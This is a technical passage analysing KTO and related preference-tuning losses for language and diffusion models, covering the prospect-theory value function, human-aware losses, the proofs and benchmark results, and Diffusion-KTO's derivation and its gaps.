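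The logistic curve also bends much more than the power curve fitted to people's choices. Between a gain of 4 and a gain of 40, the slope of the power curve falls by 24%, while the slope of the logistic curve, with beta at 0.1, falls by 93%.

### Estimating the reference point

Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling many replies from the tuned model at every step, which is slow. KTO instead uses the replies already in the batch and pairs each prompt with the reply to the next prompt. It averages the implicit rewards of these mismatched pairs, replaces a negative average with zero, and uses the result for every example in the batch:

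$$\hat z_0 = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r(c_i, x_{i+1})\Big)$$

with the last prompt taking the first reply. If four mismatched pairs have implicit rewards of 3, −1, 4 and 2, the estimate is 2. The matched replies would be less suitable, because they are often in the data precisely because they are very good or very bad, and so have unusually large implicit rewards.

Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased. A mismatched reply answers a different question, so its implicit reward mostly reflects how tuning has changed the probability of irrelevant text. They argue that people's own reference points are also biased, because people give too much weight to outputs they have judged recently. This is plausible, but nothing suggests that the two biases have the same size or direction. When the reference model has already been through SFT on the desirable replies,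 the estimate quickly approaches zero, so developers can set it to zero and save the computation.

### Departures from prospect theory

KTO uses the value function but leaves out probability weighting. Ethayarajh and colleagues say they omitted it because people don't see the full distribution of a language model's possible replies.

It also has no loss aversion by default, because $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are both 1 and the logistic curve is symmetric about the reference point. With $\beta = 0.1$, moving 10 nats from the reference point changes the value by 0.23 in either direction. Descriptions of the method often miss this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, says that loss aversion makes the penalty for bad text stronger than the reward for good text, but gives both default weights as 1.

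The weights matter more when one label is much more common than the other. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le 1.5$$

With ten undesirable replies for every desirable one, this means setting $\lambda_U$ to 1 and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. The desirable examples then have 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. With balanced data, a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 would make this ratio 0.44, well below that range.

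The range comes from experiments in which a ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on imbalanced samples from three preference datasets, and 1 to 1 worked best on UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-rated replies. Ethayarajh and colleagues suspect that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and say that a ratio below 1 may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output. The weights are therefore settings to tune for each task, and their best values are weak evidence of how people experience losses.

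The last departure is that KTO weights replies by their label, whereas prospect theory uses the reference point to decide what counts as a loss. KTO applies $\lambda_D$ to desirable replies and $\lambda_U$ to undesirable ones, regardless of whether their implicit rewards are above or below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the weights match the original coefficient only if training ends with every desirable reply above the reference point and every undesirable one below it.

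An undesirable label also flips the curve. A reply with that label has a high value when the model has become unlikely to write it, even if everyone hated the reply. The vertical axis therefore measures how well the model has followed the label, whereas in the gambling experiments it measured how good or bad an outcome felt.

### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a broader family of human-aware losses, or HALOs. The name is an analogy with "hardware-aware" methods, and they say it doesn't imply that a loss function is fully aware of human behaviour. A loss belongs to the family if one can write it as

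$$\mathbb{E}\Big[a\; v\big(r(c,x) - \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim Q}[r(c,x')]\big)\Big] + C$$

Here $v$ is a value function that never decreases, and $Q$ is a distribution of outputs that supplies the reference point. The coefficient $a$ is nonzero and can differ between examples, and $C$ is a constant that depends only on the data. The reward $r$ is the implicit reward, possibly multiplied by a factor such as beta.

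DPO fits once the losing reply becomes part of the input. Let $Q$ always return the loser $x^l$, multiply the implicit reward by beta, use $\log\sigma$ as the value function, and set $a=-1$ and $C=0$. The expression inside the average becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\, r(c,x^w) - \beta\, r(c,x^l)\big)$$

which is the DPO loss. DPO thus judges the winner against one particular reply, and KTO judges every reply against the model's average.

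DPO's value function is loss averse, while KTO's default value function is not. Starting from the reference point, a gain of 1 on DPO's scale raises $\log\sigma$ by 0.38, while a loss of 1 lowers it by 0.62, or 1.6 times as much. For changes of 3, the ratio is 3.7. DPO's value function lacks the convex part of the S shape because $\log\sigma$ is concave on both sides of the reference point.

A loss can belong to the family even if its value function is a straight line, with no S shape or loss aversion. The definition still excludes some methods, including ordinary SFT. When the tuned model and the reference model are identical, every implicit reward is zero, so the loss must be the same no matter which model is used for both. The SFT loss doesn't meet this requirement because it depends on the probability the model assigns to the training text.

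Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether being a HALO matters by comparing two HALOs (DPO and an offline version of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method) with two non-HALO methods on seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The HALOs did at least as well at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters up. Two methods of each kind are too few to show that being a HALO caused the difference. The more useful finding was that the offline PPO variant, which gave every good reply a reward of +1 and every bad one −1, performed as well as DPO on all but the largest model. This suggested that binary labels might be enough.

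### Do the theorems explain KTO's performance?

The KTO paper uses three mathematical results to explain how a method that learns from a weaker signal could match DPO. Its current version has revised proofs and wording.

One result says that extreme examples stop affecting training. For $z = r - z_0$, the gradient of an example's loss is

$$\mp\,\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x\mid c)$$

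with a minus sign for desirable replies and a plus sign for undesirable ones. The product $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ goes to zero in both directions, so the gradient does too, provided that the gradient of the log-probability stays bounded. The proof is short and correct. With beta at 0.1, the push drops to a tenth of its maximum about 36 nats from the reference point, and with beta at 0.5 after about 7.

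Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this helps with noisy labels, because a "desirable" reply with a very negative implicit reward may be mislabelled. But it may also be a good reply that is hard to learn, and the loss treats both cases the same way. They acknowledge this risk and suggest a lower beta and more passes over the data. There is also no protection at the start of training, because every example is then at the reference point, where the push is strongest. A wrong label has its full effect until the other examples have moved the model far enough away from it.

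Two reward functions can predict the same choices but imply different values. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all replies to a prompt doesn't affect DPO, but it changes $\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))$ if $z_0$ stays fixed. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that fitting preferences well doesn't determine how much value people get from the replies.

This holds for a reference point from outside the model, such as what a user expected before reading the reply. But the reference point in a human-aware loss is an average reward. If every reward rises by 2, the average also rises by 2, so each reward's difference from the average stays the same. KTO's implicit reward leaves even less room for such a shift, because the two models' probabilities fully determine that reward. The theorem therefore doesn't show that KTO recovers information that DPO misses.

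Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this result may explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. On prompts from the OpenAssistant dataset, human judges preferred the KTO model's reply to the dataset's own reply 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for DPO, a lead of 10.8 points. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, a lead of 5.2 points. Based on the paper's confidence intervals, and treating the four figures as independent, the difference between these leads is about one standard error, so it may be due to chance.

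The third result is about contradictory preferences. Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, $a$ and $b$, and a share $p$ of the recorded choices, more than half, favours $a$. The model that minimises the DPO loss then has

$$\frac{p_\theta(a)}{p_\theta(b)} = \Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

When 60% of choices favour $a$ and beta is 0.1, DPO multiplies the odds of $a$ over $b$ by about 58. If the reference model made $b$ more than 58 times as probable as $a$, the tuned model still produces $b$, the minority choice, more often. This can easily happen with long texts, where a log-probability difference of 10 nats means odds of about 22,000 to 1. By contrast, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO update with equal weights always raises the probability of $a$ relative to $b$.

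The comparison is uneven because it sets the end of DPO training against a single step of KTO. A DPO step from the reference model also raises the odds of $a$, but DPO stops when the implied probability of choosing $a$ matches the recorded share. KTO's updates get smaller but never change direction, so with unlimited training, an output preferred by even a 51% majority would end up with all the probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

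Their guarantee also requires equal weights. If $\lambda_D$ is 4/3 of $\lambda_U$, which is within the recommended range for balanced data, and the majority is below about 57%, the loss falls when both replies become more probable, and the result depends on the model's starting point. Contradictory labels of this kind are common in Pick-a-Pic.

### Results on language models

The main experiments used the same seven models from the Pythia and Llama families, and GPT-4 compared each tuned model's replies with those in the dataset. After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO was significantly better on the Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. Ethayarajh and colleagues also observed that DPO without SFT made models ramble and invent further turns of the conversation, while KTO did not.

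Most of this data came from preference pairs, with the winner labelled desirable and the loser undesirable. To check whether KTO was benefiting from the pairing, the team randomly discarded 90% of the desirable replies, raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33, and still got a better 7-billion-parameter Llama model than with DPO on all the pairs. In another test, they kept only one OpenAssistant reply per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data. The resulting Mistral model had a win rate of 63.1% over the dataset's replies, against 60.0% for DPO, each with a margin of error of almost 4 points. These tests show that KTO can work without pairs, though the second doesn't clearly favour either method.

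The largest difference came from Zephyr-β-SFT, a model based on Mistral 7B, after one pass over UltraFeedback. The table includes variants of KTO with one part of the loss changed. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard consists of difficult reasoning tasks. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model judges replies to instructions against a baseline. All scores are percentages.

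| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one reply per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 11.6 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, concave curve ($\log\sigma$) | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| KTO, straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |

The concave variant is the most informative. It changes only the curve, replacing the S shape with DPO's value function, and keeps the single labels and the reference point. Its scores are close to DPO's on all three tests, so in this experiment most of KTO's advantage seems to come from the convex part of the curve, which flattens so that replies far below the reference point have little effect on training. Removing the reference point lowers the scores much less. The straight line doesn't flatten on either side, and its BIG-Bench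 Hard score collapses.

Loss aversion didn't improve performance. With $\lambda_U$ fixed at 1, lowering $\lambda_D$ to 0.5 makes losses count twice as much as gains, roughly as in the gambling experiments, but scores fell to 47.0 on GSM8K and 30.5 on BIG-Bench Hard. Raising $\lambda_D$ to 2 also hurt, with scores of 43.0 on GSM8K and 45.3 on BIG-Bench Hard. KTO did worse than DPO on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, scoring 31.2 against 36.5. All these figures come from one starting model and one dataset, and the tables give no error bars.

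*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which introduced Diffusion-KTO, cites KTO's lead over DPO and its resilience to noise as experimental findings. The evidence for resilience comes mainly from the theorems, since Ethayarajh and colleagues report no experiment that adds wrong labels in controlled amounts. Later comparisons haven't consistently reproduced the lead over DPO.

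*SimPO* (2024), which introduces a rival loss, compares the methods in four settings. In all four, KTO scored 1.3 to 7.2 points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) re-evaluates the models released with SimPO, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. For Llama-3-8B, KTO was below DPO on four of five scores. This confirms the ranking under another judge but adds no new training runs.

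Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes with the same code and data but different losses. On GSM8K, KTO scored 51.15% and DPO 49.08% with 1.5 billion parameters. With 7 billion, KTO scored 80.21% and DPO 83.85%. Li also tested 20 losses, including KTO, at the smaller size with five runs each, and none was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. This isn't a direct replication, because Li trained on mathematics problems and the original experiment trained on general instructions, but KTO's 13.5-point lead in the original looks like the exception.

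KTO is still used where feedback is naturally binary. *Step-KTO* (2025) applies it to the separate steps of a mathematical solution, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it to tune models that write code. KTO is practical for such work because a solution or program can pass or fail without being compared with another.

### Restoring probability weighting

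Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, added the half of prospect theory that KTO had left out. They assume that people misjudge what a language model is likely to write as they misjudge the odds of a gamble, by giving too much weight to extreme outcomes. A method that maximises perceived value should then train on outputs in the proportions people perceive. They argue that online methods tend to beat offline ones because replies the model writes during training come closer to these proportions than a fixed dataset does.

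Nobody can measure perceived probabilities over all possible texts, so the team first derived a rule that rejects tokens at random according to the weighting curve. For practical use, they simplified it to two changes that work with KTO, DPO or GRPO:

- Every few steps, training updates the reference model with the tuned model's weights from just before the latest update.
- Before computing the loss, training clips each token's probability ratio between the tuned and reference models. The best range was 0.22 to 4.48.

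They tested the changes by tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for reply length.

| Method | Offline | Offline with both changes | Online | Online with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.40 | 22.19 | 22.45 | 22.79 |
| DPO | 18.07 | 24.82 | 24.96 | 26.84 |
| GRPO | 15.52 | 25.24 | 25.05 | 26.10 |

The offline methods caught up with their online versions, although KTO did so only when win rates were adjusted for length. Its unadjusted win rate rose only from 14.13% to 14.70%, compared with 19.47% online, and its replies became about 15% shorter. With training replies from a different model, the unadjusted rate rose from 15.28% to 20.30%, so the effect varies with the data. In a mathematics test, GRPO with both changes matched ordinary online GRPO while collecting new samples 64 times less often.

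It is less clear that probability weighting explains the gains. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which the team justifies by saying that people's standards change as the model improves. Clipping accounted for the rest, and it is only loosely related to human perception. The random rule follows the human weighting curve when one of its parameters equals the curve's exponent, a number between 0 and 1. The proof that the rule becomes clipping takes that parameter to infinity, so clipping does not depend on the human exponent. The team chose the clipping range based on results with language models.

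Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh acknowledge that prospect theory may not extend from money to generated text. All their experiments use text, and there seems to be no published version of the method for images. Adapting it would take some work, because it clips each token's probability and a diffusion model has no tokens.

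## Carrying the loss over to diffusion models

KTO needs the implicit reward of every output. A diffusion model can't readily compute this reward for a finished picture, but it can for a single denoising step, because each step is a draw from a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and spread. Diffusion-KTO therefore applies the value function to steps instead of whole pictures. The justification comes from D3PO, an earlier method that learns from preference pairs.

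### Denoising as a series of decisions

*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) applies DPO to pictures that the generator makes during training. Treating the whole denoising path as one output takes too much memory, because a path usually contains 20 to 50 half-finished images and each needs about 6 gigabytes during training, over 100 gigabytes in total. The paper's method, D3PO, therefore updates the model on one step at a time.

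They describe denoising as a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. The state $s$ consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action $a$ is the next, slightly cleaner image. The policy, the generator's rule for choosing actions, is the Gaussian $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$.

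Even an expert would struggle to rate an image that is still mostly noise, so D3PO works with the optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$. This is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then choosing as well as possible. The goal at each state has the same form as DPO's goal for whole outputs:

$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q^*(s,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

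The same algebra then gives the best policy $p^*$ and, solved for the action value,

$$Q^*(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(a\mid s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s)$$

Yang and colleagues write this relation without its last term, the one that makes the probabilities sum to one. In D3PO the omission is harmless at the first step, because both pictures in a pair start from the same noise and $Z(s)$ cancels. At later steps the two noisy images differ, and so do their values of $Z(s)$. Without that term, the log ratio measures how good a step is relative to other steps available from the same state, but not how promising the state itself is.

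People judge only the finished pictures, so D3PO also needs a rule for passing their verdict back to the steps. It assumes that if a person prefers one picture, every step on its path was better than the matching step on the other path. Yang and colleagues compare this to game-playing programs that give every move in a won game the same credit. The loss is then DPO's, with steps in place of outputs:

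$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(a^w\mid s^w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^w\mid s^w)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(a^l\mid s^l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^l\mid s^l)}\right)\right]$$

The derivation also replaces a path's actual reward with its expected value. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can change the predicted probability of a choice, but the limit is loose. If action values span a range of 2 and the variance of the reward is 0.1, the limit is 0.49, and it holds with only 90% probability.

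D3PO worked in experiments that mostly used Stable Diffusion 1.5. When a computed score such as the LAION aesthetics rating was used to choose the preferred picture, D3PO performed nearly as well as methods that train directly on the score. The team also collected human judgements of how well pictures matched their prompts, over ten rounds with 4,000 prompts each. New raters then compared pictures from four models on 300 prompts. They favoured D3PO 55.7% of the time, a reward-weighted method 18.7%, the untuned model 14.7%, and a model trained only on the preferred pictures 11.0%.

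Some of the feedback in the D3PO experiments was binary. To reduce deformed hands, the team generated seven pictures from the same starting noise, marked the deformed ones, and assumed that every unmarked picture was better than every marked one. This turned single labels into the pairs that D3PO's loss requires. Diffusion-KTO can use single labels directly, although its own experiments converted pairs into single labels.

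### Adding the value function

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* begins with D3PO's action value and passes it through a utility function $U$, measured from a reference point:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim p_\theta}\big[U\big(Q(s,a)-Q_{\text{ref}}\big)\big]$$

The team then makes three changes. They replace $Q$ with beta times the current model's log ratio, replace the model's own samples with images from a dataset $\mathcal D$, and add a sign $w$, which is $+1$ for a desirable image and $-1$ for an undesirable one. This gives the Diffusion-KTO objective:

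$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim\mathcal D,\;t}\left[U\left(w(x_0)\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}-Q_{\text{ref}}\right)\right)\right]$$

The team chose KTO's logistic curve for $U$ after trying other shapes. They replaced KTO's two weights, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, with $\gamma$, which sets how often training draws a desirable image.

The reference point is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the tuned and reference models' distributions for the next step. This choice also compensates for the missing $Z(s)$. For the best policy, the average action value at a state is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}+\beta\log Z(s)$, so subtracting that average removes $Z(s)$ and leaves $\beta$ times the difference between the log ratio and the KL divergence. This is exact only if every state has its own reference point, but training uses a shared estimate.

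### From probabilities to squared errors

Both models' distributions for a step have the same spread $\sigma_t$ and differ only in their means, $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. The log ratio is therefore

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}=\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2-\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

It is positive when the tuned model's mean is closer to the next image.

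The dataset has no record of $x_{t-1}$, but the training program mixed the noise into the picture itself, so it knows how $x_{t-1}$ would be distributed given the picture and $x_t$. Averaging the log ratio over that distribution gives

$$\kappa_t\Big(\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2\Big),\qquad \kappa_t=\frac{b_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2(1-b_t)(1-a_t)}$$

where $b_t=1-a_t/a_{t-1}$ is the variance of the fresh noise that the forward process adds at step $t$. The reference model's error comes first, so the reward is positive when the tuned model denoises the image better.

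The exact weight $\kappa_t$ varies a lot. With Ho and colleagues' noise schedule, and $\sigma_t^2$ equal to $b_t$, it is 0.5 at step 1, about 0.010 at step 100, 0.0055 at step 500 and 0.010 at step 1,000. Practical losses usually replace it with a constant. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), for instance, arrives at the Diffusion-DPO loss by treating a ratio of noise variances at neighbouring steps as approximately 1. With the remaining constants folded into beta, the reward becomes

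$$R=\beta\,(E_{\text{ref}}-E_\theta)$$

where $E_{\text{ref}}$ and $E_\theta$ are the two models' squared errors on the same noisy image. This is $-\beta D$ in the notation used earlier for Diffusion-DPO.

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* leaves its objective in terms of log ratios. It doesn't specify whether the squared error is a sum or an average over the image, or whether any other constant multiplies it. The calculations below assume an average with no other constant.

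Under that assumption, the paper's beta of 5,000 is less extreme than it looks next to the values used for language models, such as 0.1. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on a compressed image of 16,384 numbers, so lowering the average error by 0.0002 lowers the total error by about 3.3. If the improvement were the same at all 1,000 steps, Ho and colleagues' exact weights would give a log ratio of roughly 30 nats for the whole path. Diffusion-KTO turns the same improvement into a reward of 1 at each step, which corresponds to a beta of about 0.03 on the path's log ratio.

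### Turning pairs into single labels

Pick-a-Pic v2 records choices between two images, so the Diffusion-KTO team had to convert these into labels for individual images. They labelled an image desirable if a user had preferred it at least once, and undesirable otherwise. This gave 237,530 desirable images, about a quarter of the total, and 690,538 undesirable ones.

An image that won one comparison but lost another counts as desirable. The team also tried a stricter rule that required an image to win every comparison it appeared in. The looser rule gave a higher average PickScore on the HPS v2 prompts, but this test is circular because PickScore was also trained on Pick-a-Pic.

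The evidence for the undesirable label is weak. Because the app replaces rejected images, an image that never won has usually lost only one comparison, perhaps to an excellent image. Pairwise comparisons don't record whether an image is good in absolute terms, and converting them to labels doesn't add that information.

### The training loop

Training starts with two identical copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of which stays frozen as the reference model. Each iteration then works as follows:

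1. For each place in the batch, choose the desirable set with probability gamma, which is 0.8, or the undesirable set otherwise. Draw an image and its prompt at random from that set.
2. Pick a random step $t$, draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and mix it into the image to get $x_t$.
3. Give the same noisy image, step number and prompt to both models, and measure how far each one's guess is from the actual noise.
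4. Subtract the tuned model's squared error from the reference model's and multiply by beta. This is the reward $R$.
5. Estimate the reference point by averaging rewards over unrelated pairs of states and actions in the batch. If the average is negative, use zero.
6. Subtract the reference point from the reward, reverse the sign if the image is undesirable, and apply the logistic function. This is the value.
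7. Adjust the tuned model's parameters to raise the average value.

The paper's formula for the batch estimate omits beta, although the definition of $Q_{\text{ref}}$ includes it. The estimate has to include beta too, because otherwise the reference point would be 5,000 times too small and negligible beside the reward.

The team trained on four NVIDIA A6000 graphics cards with two images per card, using the Adam optimiser. They ran 10,000 iterations with a base learning rate of $10^{-7}$ and 1,000 warm-up steps. The average PickScore rose with beta across the tested range of 2,000 to 5,000, though by less and less, so a beta above 5,000 might do slightly better.

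At eight images per iteration, training makes 80,000 draws in total, unless the code combines several batches before each update, which the paper doesn't mention. About 64,000 of those draws are desirable images, which cover at most 27% of the desirable set. The other 16,000 cover at most 2.3% of the undesirable set. So the published model learned from only a small part of its 928,068 labelled images, mostly desirable ones.

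A batch of eight also makes the reference point vary from batch to batch. Each batch mixes different diffusion steps. Noise is much harder to predict when the image contains little of it, so rewards from different steps aren't naturally on the same scale.

Unlike a language model, a diffusion model doesn't need a batch estimate at a single step. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same spread depends only on the distance between their means, so here it equals

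$$\kappa_t\,\|\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

Both predictions are already available in step 3, so computing an exact reference point for each image would take almost no extra computation. It might not work better, though, because if $\kappa_t$ also stayed in the reward, an image whose noise the tuned model predicts perfectly would have a reward equal to its own reference point and would count as neither a gain nor a loss.

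### One image under both labels

Suppose the reference model's error on a noisy image is 0.1200 and the tuned model's is 0.1198. With a beta of 5,000, the reward is $5{,}000\times0.0002=1.0$. If the reference point is 0.2, the reward is 0.8 above it. For a desirable image, the value is $\sigma(0.8)=0.69$, and the slope of the value curve there is $0.69\times0.31=0.21$. The update lowers the tuned model's error further.

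If the same image is undesirable, the input to the logistic function becomes $-0.8$ and the value falls to 0.31. The slope is still 0.21, but the update now raises the error. The table shows other cases with the same reference error and reference point.

| Label | Tuned model's error | Reward | Value | Slope | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 0.1198 | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.21 | Lowers the error |
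| Undesirable | 0.1198 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.21 | Raises the error |
| Undesirable | 0.1202 | −1.0 | 0.77 | 0.18 | Raises the error |
| Desirable | 0.1190 | 5.0 | 0.99 | 0.008 | Lowers the error, very weakly |
| Desirable | 0.1210 | −5.0 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Lowers the error, very weakly |

In the last row, the tuned model's denoising error on a picture that somebody liked has risen by less than 1%, yet training hardly corrects it. With a beta of 5,000, the slope drops to a tenth of its maximum once the error is about 0.0007 away from the point where the value is 0.5.

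The gradient shows what the method does in plainer terms. Taking the negative of the value as the loss, and treating the reference point as a constant as KTO does, the gradient for one image is

$$w\,\beta\,\sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta E_\theta,\qquad z=w\,(R-Q_{\text{ref}})$$

The last factor is the gradient of the ordinary noise-prediction loss. Diffusion-KTO therefore applies SFT with a changing weight to each desirable image and the reverse of SFT to undesirable ones. As in KTO, the curve has no effect until the tuned model differs from the reference.

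This is also why the method needs little compute and memory. Each image needs one pass through the tuned network and one through the reference, and training doesn't need to store a whole denoising path. Sampling from the finished model takes as much compute as it did before tuning.

### Gaps in the derivation

D3PO derives its relation between action values and log ratios from an objective with a KL penalty, and the relation holds only for the policy that maximises that objective. Diffusion-KTO uses the relation in an objective without the penalty. If the action values were fixed and known, the best policy under this new objective would always take the step with the highest value, for any increasing $U$. The log ratio would then have no particular connection with the action value, so the relation fails even at the new objective's optimum.

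Training also applies the relation to the current model long before that model reaches an optimum. DPO does the same, but the step is justified in DPO because every model is optimal for some reward function, so adjusting the model amounts to searching for the reward function that best explains the recorded choices. That justification doesn't carry over to Diffusion-KTO, which doesn't fit a model of people's choices. Once the current model's log ratio replaces $Q$, the sign $w$ is the only part of the objective that reflects human judgement. Without it, training would make every image in the dataset more probable, including those that people rejected.

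Switching from the model's own samples to a fixed dataset is just as large a step. D3PO generated new pictures in every round, so the model had reached every state it trained on. Pick-a-Pic's pictures come from other generators, and their noisy versions come from the forward noising process. The loss doesn't correct for this difference. An average over the model's own steps would measure the value of its current output, while an average over the dataset measures how well it has followed the labels on other models' output. KTO makes the same switch for language models, but it can compute the probability of each recorded reply exactly.

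Applying the curve to each step separately can also understate or overstate the value of the image as a whole. Diffusion-DPO's upper bound relies on a convex function, and the S-shaped curve is not convex throughout, so Diffusion-KTO has no such bound. Suppose an image is 4 above the reference point at one step and 1 below it at another. The curve gives the average position, 1.5 above, a value of 0.82, but the values of the two steps average 0.63. If the image is instead 4 below at one step and 1 above at the other, the average position has a value of 0.18, but the values of the two steps average 0.37.

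Finally, every noisy version of an image gets the same label as the finished image, as in D3PO. At the noisiest steps, a desirable and an undesirable image for the same prompt are nearly identical inputs to the network, but their updates pull it in opposite directions.

The loss can still work as a form of weighted fine-tuning. But the mathematics can't establish that Diffusion-KTO maximises human utility, so evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

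### Optimising the distribution of pictures directly

Kawata, Oko and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Distributional Optimization for Provable Alignment of Diffusion Models*, avoid splitting the loss into steps. They look for the best distribution $q$ of finished pictures:

$$\min_q\; F(q)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

$F$ can be the loss of DPO, KTO or another method. It depends on the ratio $q/p_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally out of reach for a diffusion model. Their solution is to learn the ratio itself. A separate network $f$ takes a finished picture and returns a single number, and the ratio is then

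$$\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}=\frac{e^{-f(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{-f(x')}\big]}$$

The denominator is an average over pictures from the untuned generator, which anyone with the generator can estimate by sampling.

For KTO, they assume that every possible picture is either desirable or undesirable, so people never disagree about one. The labelled pictures also come from the reference model itself, unlike those in Pick-a-Pic. For a desirable picture the loss is

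$$\lambda_D\left[1-\sigma\left(k\log\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})\right)\right]$$

and for an undesirable one the sign inside $\sigma$ is reversed and $\lambda_U$ replaces $\lambda_D$. The factor $k$ multiplies only the log ratio, whereas beta in KTO multiplies the reference point too.

The first of the algorithm's two phases, dual averaging, finds the ratio. In each round, the program generates pictures with the reference model and calculates how the loss would change if $q$ gave each one slightly more probability. It then trains $f$ to match a weighted average of these changes from all rounds so far.

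For KTO, the calculation includes how $q$ affects the reference point, which ordinary KTO training treats as a constant. This effect discourages drift from the reference model for desirable pictures, because a higher reference point lowers their value, and encourages drift for undesirable ones.

The second phase generates pictures using Doob's h-transform, which leaves the original generator unchanged and adds a correction to its prediction at each denoising step. The correction points towards noisy images that tend to end in pictures with a high ratio. In the simplest version, the program finds the correction by running the reference model from the current image to a finished picture many times and averaging $e^{-f}$ over the results.

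Kawata and colleagues prove that if $F$ is convex, the weighted average of the gap to the best achievable loss shrinks in proportion to $1/K$ over $K$ rounds, apart from errors in training $f$. The result doesn't require the distribution to form one compact cluster, an assumption that makes many earlier guarantees inapplicable to images. But KTO's S-shaped curve generally makes the loss non-convex, and for non-convex losses they prove only that successive distributions get closer together and the process approaches a stationary point, which need not be the best solution.

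Both results assume that the change in loss per unit of added probability stays within a fixed bound for every possible $q$. For KTO, this change includes the logarithm of $q/p_{\text{ref}}$, which is unbounded unless the ratio is limited. A separate theorem on sampling accuracy does assume that the ideal ratio stays between two positive constants. In an image experiment, the team clipped the calculated changes to between −20 and 20 to keep training stable.

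All the experiments use the DPO loss, so they don't show how the KTO version performs. The most informative experiment used two clusters of points on a plane, with points closer to the centre of the right-hand cluster always preferred.

| Model | True DPO loss | Approximate bound minimised in training | Average distance from the preferred point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.346 | – | 3.26 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 50 iterations | 0.340 | 0.311 | 3.01 |
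| Diffusion-DPO, 200 iterations, with extra regularisation | 0.343 | 0.337 | 3.30 |
| Kawata and colleagues' method | 0.328 | – | 2.02 |

The supposed upper bound in Diffusion-DPO was below the true loss in both runs. Kawata and colleagues attribute this to using the forward recipe in place of the model's own denoising path, and Diffusion-KTO relies on the same substitution. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because they had to estimate the true loss for Diffusion-DPO from a limited number of sampled paths.

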